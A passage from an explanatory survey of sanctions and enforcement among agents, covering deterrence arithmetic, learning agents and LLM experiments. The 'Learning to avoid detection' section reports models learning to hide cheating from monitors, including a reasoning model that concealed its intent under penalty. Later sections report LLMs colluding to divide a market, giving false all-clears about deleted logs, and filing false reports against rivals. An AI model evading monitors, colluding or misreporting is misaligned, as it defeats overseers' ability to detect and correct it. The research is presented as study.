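Exclusion stops cowards from wasting weapons, but an agent without weapons is less useful in the next fight. The study compared three ways to set the length of exclusion. Fixed exclusion always lasts the same number of levels. Health-dependent exclusion is one level longer for agents much healthier than average and one level shorter for agents much weaker. Graduated exclusion grows by one level with each repeat violation, up to a maximum. The study varied the length from 0 to 10 and measured how far the group got, averaged over 30 runs for each setting.

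Fixed exclusion worked best at a length of four levels, and the group did badly with no exclusion or with seven levels or more. When each new chair cancelled the previous chair's sanctions, the best length was two. Health-dependent exclusion also worked best at a starting length of about four, and it outperformed fixed exclusion at very short lengths. Under graduated exclusion, results improved as the maximum rose to five levels and stayed about the same above that.

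Blackledge and colleagues say in their abstract that graduated sanctions outperform the alternatives, but they report in their summary of the experiments that all three methods work equally well at the best exclusion length. The advantage of graduation is that setting the maximum too high does no damage, which is useful because a real group cannot run hundreds of trials to find the best length. A high maximum is harmless because an agent must serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels, ten in total, before it faces one of five. Blackledge and colleagues think that agents never got that far, so a maximum of ten was much the same as a maximum of five. They suggest that agents may also have changed their behaviour between sanctions, but the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of letting agents rearm.

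Rockenbach and Wolff found a similar pattern among people in *The Dose Does it*, an experiment with public goods games in which earlier earnings limit what a player can contribute later. When high contributors punished too readily, their groups tended to get stuck in costly rounds of punishment and retaliation. When they were more patient, even groups that began badly did well. In both studies, punishment reduces the target's ability to contribute, so misjudging its severity early on does more harm.

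### Designing a sanction ladder

An operator that wants escalating penalties has to choose the first penalty, how steeply penalties rise, the final penalty, how long violations count, and how an agent can return to a lower penalty level.

The right first step depends on which agents the operator expects. A calculating agent loses nothing from a warning, so it will overdraw until it gets one. Starting with a fine of 40 avoids this, but is harsh on newcomers that misunderstood the quota. A warning makes more sense if most violations are accidents, or if an owner will repair an agent after hearing about the fault. The first step can also depend on how serious the violation is. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, bases a penalty mainly on the gravity of the violation, and also considers the employer's size, good faith and history, according to its *Field Operations Manual*. A pool's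 operator could similarly warn an agent for taking one unit too many and suspend it at once for emptying the tank.

Each step added to the ladder before expulsion lets an agent that ignores penalties overdraw four more times on average. Such an agent overdraws an average of 16 times under a ladder of warning, fine, suspension and expulsion, compared with 12 times under a three-step ladder. The fourth step lowers the well-meaning agent's chance of expulsion within 40 rounds from 1.4% to about 0.2%, which hardly seems worth four more overdrafts. A steep ladder also gives agents more reason to discard their records. If the fine rises from 40 to 80, each overdraft costs an agent with a record 10 units more on average, so a persistent violator would rather pay 5 for a new name.

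The most severe penalty should be exclusion, since a fine does not stop an agent that ignores penalties. Blackledge and colleagues' results suggest that a severe maximum penalty does little harm as long as ordinary members rarely reach it.

Whether honest agents reach the highest penalty depends on how long violations stay on the record. Suppose the operator wrongly penalises honest agents in 5% of rounds and expels agents at the third penalty. If penalties never expire, an agent that always complies has a 32% chance of expulsion within 40 rounds, and the operator will eventually expel everyone. Cason and Gangadharan note the same problem in a 1984 scheme by Joseph Greenberg, which places habitual offenders in a group that they can never leave. The scheme greatly reduces violations, but if inspectors make mistakes, every firm ends up in that group. If the operator counts only the last ten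 rounds, an honest agent's chance of three penalties in any given ten rounds is about 1%, while a constant violator's is 47%. But a calculating agent can then wait for old violations to expire before violating again, so the operator still needs to make the fine for each detected violation large enough to deter by itself.

Finally, violators need a high enough chance of returning to good standing to make compliance worthwhile, but not so high that violations carry little penalty. In Harrington's scheme with a compliance cost of 200, a 10% chance of return is too low, because a firm in the bad group does better by always violating. At 90%, the firm complies while in the bad group, but it leaves so quickly that it still violates in 69% of all rounds. A 25% chance is just enough to make compliance worthwhile, and the firm would violate in only 38% of rounds, though the regulator would have to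 inspect more often. However, complying would save the firm only about 3% compared with always violating, and the students in the experiment often ignored much larger differences.

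## How learning agents and language models respond to penalties

The deterrence calculation assumes that an agent knows its gain, the penalty and the detection probability, but many agents know none of these in advance. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, observes the rewards and comes to favour those that brought high rewards. A language model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so a penalty can affect it only through text it reads.

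### Rare and delayed penalties

A simple reinforcement learner keeps an estimate V of what each action pays and updates it after every try:

new V = old V + α × (reward − old V).

The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a learner in the pool has a step size of 0.1, values compliance at 0 and starts with an estimate of 0 for overdrawing. An overdraft brings 10 units minus any penalty. The learner tries overdrawing first and then picks whichever action has the higher estimate. The table compares three schemes with the same average penalty of 12.5 units per overdraft.

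| Detection probability | Penalty | Average overdrafts up to the first penalty | Estimate if the penalty comes then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 4 | −1.6 |
| 0.01 | 1,250 | 100 | −115 |

A calculating agent would comply from the start under all three schemes. The learner complies only after it has paid a penalty, and a higher penalty does not make that happen sooner. In the second scheme, one penalty may not be enough. If the learner first overdraws six times without a penalty, its estimate is still slightly above 0 after a penalty of 50, so it overdraws again.

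Reward clipping can also limit the effect of very large penalties. Developers often clip rewards, capping their size to keep learning stable. If the program clips them at 10 units in either direction, a detected overdraft counts as −10, whether the fine is 50 or 5,000. If an undetected overdraft counts as +10 and the detection probability is 0.25, the average clipped reward for overdrawing is 5 units. The operator would have to detect at least half of all overdrafts to deter this learner.

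Delay can make a penalty useless. If a fine arrives several rounds after the overdraft, and the learner credits every reward to its latest action, the fine lowers its estimate for whichever action it has just taken. Over time, the fines lower the estimates for overdrawing and not overdrawing about equally, so overdrawing still looks 10 units better. More capable learners pass values back from later situations to earlier ones. If they do so one step at a time and fines arrive ten rounds late, the estimate for overdrawing doesn't change until the eleventh fine. Methods that pass rewards back over many steps at once are faster, but an operator can avoid the problem by charging the fine in the same round as the overdraft.

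### Violations that come from exploration

A learner has to occasionally try actions that look inferior, or it would never detect that conditions had changed. If it picks at random between complying and overdrawing in 5% of rounds, it overdraws in at least 2.5% of rounds, however high the fine. At that minimum rate, an operator that detects each overdraw with probability 0.25 catches the learner for the third time after 480 rounds on average. A penalty ladder that expels agents at the third detection would eventually expel every such learner, including those that have learned to comply. Their owners can prevent this by letting them explore in a simulation and switching exploration off before they join the pool.

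Exploration can also undo the effect of a rare penalty. After the fine of 1,250, the learner's estimate is −115, and every undetected overdraft moves it back towards 10. The estimate becomes positive after 24 undetected overdrafts in a row, and the chance that all 24 go undetected is 79%. The learner will then probably start overdrawing again, even though the fine and the chance of detection are the same as before. This cannot happen if every overdraft is detected, so certain detection deters learners better than rare detection even when the average penalty is the same.

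When learning agents penalise one another instead of being fined by an operator, some have to learn to punish before others can learn to comply. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) proposes that rules with no effect on welfare can help by giving agents more practice in punishing. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent trains a classifier to predict what its group will disapprove of and earns an internal reward for punishing as the group does.

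Rewarding agents for compliance instead of penalising violations can distract them from their task. An article on Robohub describes an agent that earns a reward whenever it satisfies a rule about what to do when pedestrians are present. The rule is also logically satisfied when there are no pedestrians, so the agent may learn to stay on an empty road and collect rewards instead of driving to its destination. The researchers showed that in some scenarios an agent will either do this or ignore the rule, whatever rewards they choose. Their newer method penalises violations instead.

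### Noisy choice

Some agents roughly know what pays but do not always choose it, like the students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment. The logit rule is a common model of such behaviour. It gives the probability of a violation as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−D/τ)),

where D is the average payoff from violating minus the payoff from complying, and τ measures the noise in the same units. With τ close to 0, the agent nearly always picks the better option, and with a very large τ it might as well toss a coin. Many reinforcement learners use the same formula, under the name softmax, to decide how often to try each action. In the pool without false positives, D = 10 − 0.25S, which gives these violation rates:

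| Fine | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 73% | 56% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 0.7% | 27% | 44% |
| 80 | Under 0.1% | 12% | 38% |
| 120 | Under 0.1% | 1.8% | 27% |

A fine of 40 units is just enough to deter a calculating agent, but a noisy agent facing the same fine overdraws half the time. To reduce that rate to 5% when τ = 5, the operator needs a fine of (10 + 5 × ln 19)/0.25, or about 99. If the operator also penalises 5% of honest rounds, the required fine rises to about 124. In the two-agent pool, a fine that high leaves the members worse off than no enforcement unless the operator returns the money to them.

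### Learning to avoid detection

An agent is penalized only if its violation is detected, so it can avoid the penalty by complying or by hiding the violation. Suppose an agent in the pool can lower the probability of detection from 0.25 to 0.05 by tampering with its meter, at a cost of 2 units per overdraft.

| Fine | Open overdraft pays | Hidden overdraft pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
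| 160 | −30 | 0 |

Any fine between 10 and 160 makes a hidden overdraft the agent's best choice. At a fine of 50, detections fall by four-fifths once the agent switches to hiding its overdraft, and the operator may well conclude that the fine has worked. If the operator also fines honest agents in 5% of rounds, no fine will stop the tampering, because a hidden overdraft is then no riskier than compliance.

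Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives similar conditions for training AI systems. In the model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that a task cannot be solved, and it loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Covert cheating earns more than open cheating if d₁ − d₂ > c, where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities of detecting open and covert cheating and c is the cost of hiding as a share of the reward. On tasks the agent is confident it can solve, honest work may still earn more than either, in which case the penalty restores honest work. On other tasks the agent learns to cheat covertly. In one numerical example, it does so once it estimates more than an 8% chance that the task is unsolvable. Covert cheating is usually rare at first and takes time to spread, so a penalty can seem to work for a while before it fails.

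Hochberg's result is theoretical, but it agrees with an experiment by Baker and colleagues that the paper cites. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model detected cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Even very simple programs can hide penalised behaviour. When Charles Ofria eliminated digital organisms that replicated faster than their parents, the population evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

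Two remedies in the model avoid this effect. The developer can remove the reward for cheating whether or not anyone detects it, though in practice developers repair only the flaws they know about. The developer can also reward honest reports that a task is unsolvable, provided that a report earns more reward than covert cheating. Hochberg also recommends a second monitor that is not used in training. Similarly, the pool's operator could audit a random sample of withdrawals with a different method and impose no penalties for what the audit finds, so that no agent learns to evade it.

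### Penalties as information

A newcomer to the pool may not know that a quota exists. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance of one, and expects a charge after 25% of overdrafts if the quota exists and random charges in 5% of rounds if it does not. One charge after an overdraft raises its belief to 56%, while an overdraft without a charge lowers it to 16%. If it received a message naming the quota, it would know immediately. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) distinguishes between a sanction as evidence that a norm exists and as a motive to comply with it. The paper argues that the motive matters less for machines because developers can often build that motive into them.

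In *The Normative Power of Sanction*, Andrighetto and Villatoro simulate 100 agents in a model much like Villatoro and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where a penalty can come with or without the message that the defector has broken a norm. An agent recognises the norm after hearing at least two messages about it and seeing ten actions that comply with or defend it. The agent then gives the norm a weight, which falls when defectors go unpunished.

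A penalty of 3 is enough to make cooperation the better choice. In the simulation, however, it produced cooperation only when it came with the message and at least 70 agents held the norm at the start. The simulation again gives the message three times the weight of the penalty alone, so the result mostly reflects that assumption.

Experiments with people provide better evidence. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues had groups of four play a game in which each member could contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a common pot. In the middle ten of thirty rounds, some groups could fine members, some could send messages about how much members should contribute and why, and some could do both.

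| | Messages only | Fines only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution before (rounds 1–10) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| During (rounds 16–20) | 9.9 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| After (rounds 21–30) | 5.1 | 3.8 | 9.1 |

Contributions rose by 1.6 tokens with messages, 4.4 with fines and 6.2 with both, so the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate ones. Members of groups with both tools used fines less than a fifth as often as members of groups with fines alone, and their contributions stayed above the original level after the researchers removed both tools.

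### Escalating penalties in a Cournot market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a complete sanction ladder on language models. The models played two firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and another for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models in this position tend to divide the market between them without communicating.

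With the experiment's parameters, each firm earns about $1,444 per round in competitive equilibrium, where both firms make both products. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can earn $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more per round, at the expense of customers.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the models had no rules. In the second, each prompt contained a written prohibition of collusion, market division and restricted output, with a warning that somebody might monitor the firm's decisions. In the third, a program checked the public record of each round for simultaneous changes in output, unusually uniform output, concentration and specialisation. When these measures crossed fixed thresholds, it moved the firm up a ladder:

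| Step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Warning | A notice, with no cost |
| Fine | 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200 |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds |

Firms could also earn credits to lower their fines. A firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery, and each credit it used lowered its fine by one level. It could hold up to three credits, which lapsed over ten rounds, but it got no relief while the market remained too concentrated. Warnings and suspensions expired with time. Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

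Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six market configurations, three with two copies of the same model and three with different models. They ran each configuration 15 times per condition, for 90 runs per condition. They graded collusion from tier 0 (none) to tier 4 (severe) by how far firm specialisation and product concentration exceeded their levels in competitive equilibrium.

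| | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The ladder lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, but the prohibition had no reliable effect. The prohibition lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 in the market with two copies of Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 in the market with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

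The reduction is large, and it came from imposed sanctions as well as the threat of them. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The first sanction in those runs took effect around the fifth round, so the graduated penalties mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. The program imposed only 12 suspensions and blocked 244 requests for one because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. The results therefore give little evidence about suspension, except as a threat in the notices.

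It is also hard to tell whether the fines reduced collusion, because the notices advised firms to diversify across products and the collusion tier measures how little firms diversify. A model that followed this advice would have reached a lower tier without any fine. The written prohibition also forbade specialisation, but it gave a firm no feedback on its own conduct. To separate these effects, researchers would need to run one condition with notices but no fines and another with fines but no advice, as Andrighetto and colleagues did with people.

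One published notice suggests that the advice mattered. It came from a firm that had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25. Perfect market division over the 24 earlier rounds would have earned that firm about $8,500 more than competition, so fines at that rate would not have deterred a firm that weighed them against the extra profit.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no condition with a flat penalty either. Their experiment supports a package of monitoring, notices, fines and routes to recovery over a prohibition alone, but it provides no evidence that the fines needed to escalate.

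### Written rules with and without a fine

A written rule can work very well in other settings. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve language models to choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. A regulation in the prompt required purchases above $1,000 to come from vendors with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no penalty mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied in every trial. Adding a fine of $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible", had very different effects across models:

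| Model | Compliance with the rule alone | With a small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |

When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%. The logit rule cannot produce this pattern, since it predicts that compliance will be lowest with no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to the Israeli day-care centres, where a small fine made more parents late. The experiment doesn't show whether the size of the fine or the likelihood of an audit lowered compliance, because the two always rose together. A model may have treated the fine as a price, or the word "unlikely" may have implied that nobody took the rule seriously.

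The wording of the penalty had a less consistent effect. With a medium-sized penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of trials when the prompt used the word "fine", 60% with "surcharge" and 28% with "charge". Some of this variation is probably chance, since there were only 25 trials per word. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed no less to a common pot when the researchers replaced the neutral word "deduction" with "punishment".

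News of enforcement against others greatly increased compliance. With a milder wording of the regulation and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials. It complied in 92% after a colleague mentioned that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine for the same violation. The message also said that the legal department wanted staff to keep the case in mind, so it was partly a reminder of the rule. An operator could still test this easily by publishing the penalties it imposes.

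The models usually broke the written rule when it conflicted with an urgent request. Both certified vendors needed at least seven days to deliver. Under the milder wording with a small fine, no model followed the rule in more than 9% of trials when the employee asked for faster delivery. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the twelve models, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

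The toner rule probably worked better than the prohibition in the Cournot market because it was easier to apply. A model could see which vendors had a certificate. A firm in the Cournot market had to judge when making more of its cheaper product became market division, which was harder because firms also make more of their cheaper product in competitive equilibrium. The firm was also instructed to maximise profit, while the toner agent was instructed only to get good value. Where a rule is clear and the agent has little reason to break it, mentioning a weak penalty may do more harm than good.

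### Certainty, severity and the choice to take part

*Guardrails Between Agents* varied the certainty of punishment. Ten agents, all running on a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could attack, rob and intimidate one another. In one condition, the chance of proving a reported crime matched Australian police statistics. In the other, a signed record of every action provided the proof. With the signed record, the share of reports that led to a sanction rose from 42% to 92%, and total crimes over five runs fell from 154 to 118.

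The persistent offender usually committed another crime within a simulated hour of being sanctioned. Its instructions asked it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. Among the other agents, crimes fell from 28 to 11. However, only the second condition's prompt stated that a reported crime was always proven, so the agents may have responded to that sentence more than to the sanctions.

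The penalties were also too low to test whether such an agent can be deterred. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating somebody and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims or witnesses reported about one crime in three, so the average penalty per crime was about 34 points with ordinary proof and 69 with the signed record, both less than the gain. A calculating agent would therefore have offended in both conditions. The logit rule predicts the improvement among the other agents, since a noisy agent offends less as the expected penalty rises, even before the penalty exceeds the gain.

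There is less evidence on the effect of severity alone. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that simulated crime rates in *Law in Silico* (2025) fell when agents perceived the punishment as more severe. But those agents were playing people making single decisions, so the result may reflect only what language models have read about human behaviour.

Language models may also avoid a penalty by staying out of the activity. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a simulated marketplace produced 12,563 trades over 200 rounds without any enforcement. When agents could trade under contracts with a penalty for breach, there were only 2,717. Agents saw the penalty as a risk, and those that had paid one became even less willing to sign. The contracts also took several more steps than an ordinary trade, which gave agents more chances to refuse. Lopes Cardoso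 and Oliveira had built this reluctance into their simulated agents, whereas these language models showed it without being programmed to. Despite the penalty, agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due.

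## The cost of punishing and the problem of false accusations

Most of the calculations so far assumed that somebody would impose the penalty. An operator can have software do it, as in the Cournot experiment. When agents police one another, each must decide whether to spend its own resources on punishing a violator. Everybody benefits if the violator reforms, so each agent would rather let others do the punishing, which is called second-order free-riding.

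### Why each agent waits for another

Suppose four agents each receive 10 units a round and can put them into a common pot. The pot doubles and the agents share it equally, so an agent gets back 5 of the 10 units it contributes. After seeing the contributions, any agent can pay 2 units to take 6 from another.

| | Free-rider | Punisher | Each other contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 25 | – | 15 |
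| One agent punishes | 19 | 13 | 15 |

If everyone contributes, each agent earns 20, so the punished free-rider would have done better by contributing. Assume that it contributes in the next round if any agent has punished it and free-rides again otherwise. Its contribution next round is worth 5 units to each of the others, or 4.5 now with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent therefore gains by spending 2 units to punish the free-rider if no other agent will, but it gains more if another agent does so instead.

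If the three contributors all follow the same strategy, each ends up choosing at random whether to punish. Each will do this only if there is a 44% chance (2/4.5) that neither of the others will punish, so each punishes a third of the time and the free-rider escapes in 30% of cases. With two contributors it would escape in 20% of cases, and with sixteen, if the free-rider's contribution were still worth 5 units to each of them, in 42%. A larger group is therefore less likely to punish, even though it contains more potential punishers. It can avoid this by naming one agent in advance, which then cannot rely on anyone else to punish.

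Language models may behave similarly when they have to report misconduct. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether five frontier models would report that somebody had deleted entries from a log. With one teammate, they reported it in all 180 runs. Two of the models, Opus and Fable, gave a false all-clear more often with sixteen teammates than with four or eight. Unlike punishing here, reporting did not reduce the models' payoffs, so the cause may be different.

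### Punishing agents that do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy called a metanorm, under which agents must also punish those who let a violator go. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe follows the same idea by banishing members who spare a shirker.

Axelrod simulated 20 agents to test a metanorm, a rule that agents who fail to punish defectors can be punished too. An agent that defects gains 3 units, and each of the others loses 1. The others all have the same chance of seeing the defection. This chance varies randomly between occasions, and the agent knows it before deciding whether to defect. A witness can give up 2 units to make the defector lose 9. Agents differ in boldness, the highest chance of being seen at which they will still defect, and in vengefulness, the probability that they punish a defection they see. Successful agents leave more offspring.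 Without the metanorm, cooperation usually collapses, because agents that punish lose units that the others keep. With the metanorm, an agent that ignores a defection can lose 9 units for each witness that punishes it. The norm against defecting held in all five of Axelrod's 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations the norm nearly always held, but in the long run it usually collapsed. A stable norm makes enforcement hard to check, because agents then defect only if the chance of being seen is below about 2.4%. A witness that ignores a defection saves 2 units, but each of 18 others may notice the lapse, with the same low probability, and punish it by 9 units. On average, the witness does better by ignoring the defection if that probability is below 2/162, or 1.2%, which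 is true of about half the defections that occur. Vengefulness can then drift down until boldness is advantageous again.

The same arithmetic explains two further results. Galan and Izquierdo cut both the cost of punishing non-punishers and the size of that punishment to a tenth, because people who complain to a latecomer seldom complain to colleagues who said nothing. Agents could then safely ignore any defection with less than a 12% chance of being seen, and the norm collapsed quickly. When they instead raised the gain from defecting from 3 units to 10, agents took larger risks, more lapses in enforcement were visible, and the norm held in almost every run. An operator might get the same benefit by occasionally planting a violation to see who reports it.

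The model also assumes that an agent punishes non-punishers as readily as it punishes defectors. If the two tendencies were independent, agents could obey the norm and leave all enforcement to others. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points out that metanorms can lead to an infinite regress, since somebody must also punish the agents that fail to punish non-punishers. Warnakulasuriya et al. (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, describe indirect reciprocity as an alternative that does not require agents to give up short-term payoffs by punishing.

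### Paying for enforcement in advance

A group can also collect money for enforcement before anyone breaks the norm. It can see immediately which agents have not paid, but until a violation occurs, it cannot tell which agents would never punish.

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2015), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested such a fund with 238 students in 18 groups. In each of 50 rounds, the students chose one of three games or sat out for a small fixed payment. In every game, a contributor gave up 1 unit and the other players in that game shared 3. One game had no punishment. In the peer game, a contributor could pay 0.5 units per free-rider to fine each of them 1 unit. In the pool game, players could pay 0.5 units into a punishment fund at the same time as they contributed, and each payment added 1 unit to every free-rider's fine. In half the groups, the fund also fined players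 who contributed to the project but not to the fund.

| | Fund fines free-riders only | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the pool game | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on the peer game | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Pool-game choices that included paying into the fund | 5% | 99% |
| All choices that included contributing to the project | 49% | 88% |

The fund therefore needed its own metanorm, but it could enforce this easily. The fund's drawback is its running cost. If everyone cooperates, players gain 1.5 units a round in the pool game, compared with 2 in the peer game. The peer game, however, relied on a few volunteers. Players chose to punish only about one time in ten, and those who did earned less than contributors who left the punishing to them.

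People are not always willing to pay the running cost of central punishment. In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups of five voted between peer punishment and a central scheme that imposed fines automatically. Each member earned 20 points a round if nobody contributed and 40 if everybody did. Groups chose the central scheme in 86% of votes when it had no fixed cost, but in only 28% when it cost each member 5 points a round, although a working scheme would still have left each member with 35. Zhang and colleagues' fund also cost a quarter of the gain from cooperation, yet most groups chose it if it fined non-payers. One reason may be that peer punishment was weaker in their experiment, where each point spent on it took 2 points from the target, compared with 4 in Kamei and colleagues' experiment.

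### Punishment aimed at cooperators

Another weakness of peer punishment is that members can use it against anybody. In many experiments, some people punish those who contributed more than they did, which discourages the behaviour the group needs.

Collective decisions can prevent much of the punishment aimed at contributors. Groups in Kamei and colleagues' central scheme voted on whether to fine the points that members kept or the points that they contributed. About 13.3% of individual votes were for fining contributions, but only 2.3% of group decisions were. This is close to the 1.9% expected by chance if each of five members votes independently at that rate. Voting doesn't provide this protection if half the members are hostile.

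Language models that write their own rules seem to prefer central enforcement. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated over rules in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, all of which the simulation or an overseer would impose. They never proposed that an agent pay to punish another, even though one environment, a public goods game, offered that option.

Another solution is to make punishment unnecessary. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* compared eight arrangements, including costly peer sanctions and central governance, in a market of 18 agents. Mediation did best, with a neutral program carrying out trades that agents delegate to it, so neither side can take the goods and refuse to deliver. This is close to regimentation, except that agents choose whether to use it.

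### Language models that can choose a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The agents could not talk, and their identifiers changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

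Full cooperation without sanctions earns each agent 52 tokens a round, and universal free-riding earns each 40. If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. One token of punishment from each of the other six would take 18 tokens from the free-rider, making free-riding unprofitable.

The researchers compared four traditional models with models trained to reason at length before answering and with people from an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

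| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | Not reported | 1.66 | Not reported |
| **Traditional models** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
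| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

All the traditional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Cooperation among copies of o1-mini declined over time, and the agents gave as their reason for contributing nothing that it maximised their own payoff. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed roughly the same amount whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched between cooperating and defecting. Those last two were run only once each, and the others five times.

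Punishment does not explain why the traditional models cooperated, since they overwhelmingly preferred rewards and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Without punishment, an agent would on average earn 40 tokens per round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. High-effort o3-mini should therefore have earned about 47.5, so punishment must have destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent per round. That left those agents with about 37 tokens, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

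These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the difference between reasoning and traditional models may not hold more generally. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models in six games and found that reasoning variants were no less cooperative on average. In one game, ten agents in two groups drew on the same pool. When agents could pay to sanction members of their own group, play moved slightly away from the social optimum. This design makes second-order free-riding especially tempting, because restraint in one group also benefits the other, which pays nothing towards the sanctions.

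### When an accusation benefits the accuser

An operator can encourage enforcement by making reports free or by rewarding them, as the Japanese villages did when they let detectives keep the cash and sake. But an agent that benefits from another's punishment also has a reason to accuse the innocent.

Ye and Steinhardt examined this problem in their simulations of marketers, chatbots and fishing companies. Marketers compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, and pairs of chatbots compete to give the better answer to the same request. Any agent can report another, and an agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Half of the agents are bad. In one version of each simulation, these are the models with the bad training described earlier. In the other three, they are prompted to win at all costs, given a hint that they could abuse reports, or explicitly told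 to abuse them. The three simulations and four versions make 12 settings.

The simplest mechanism removes an agent after any report. With the badly trained models, it removed good marketers and chatbots nearly as fast as bad ones. In the deterrence condition, q was therefore nearly as large as p, so the threat of removal gave agents little reason to comply. Some of these models reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to make false reports.

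In the fishing simulation, the same models reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because a fishing company gains most from the removal of rivals that overfish, whereas a marketer or chatbot gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not. But the prompted agents, when told only to win at all costs, made so many false reports that the fishery collapsed within three rounds.

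Ye and Steinhardt compared this mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others:

| Mechanism | When it removes the accused | What a rejected report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | After any report | Nothing, since nobody checks reports |
| Checked | If a small language model confirms the violation | Nothing |
| Backfire | As in Checked | Removal |
| RepVote | As in Checked, but a check requires enough reports from reliable agents | Some influence |
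| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | More influence with each false report |

### Scoring the reporters

RepVote gives each agent a reliability score, which resembles the reputation scores described earlier but covers only its reports. With v reports that the checker has confirmed and f that it has rejected, the score is

R = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

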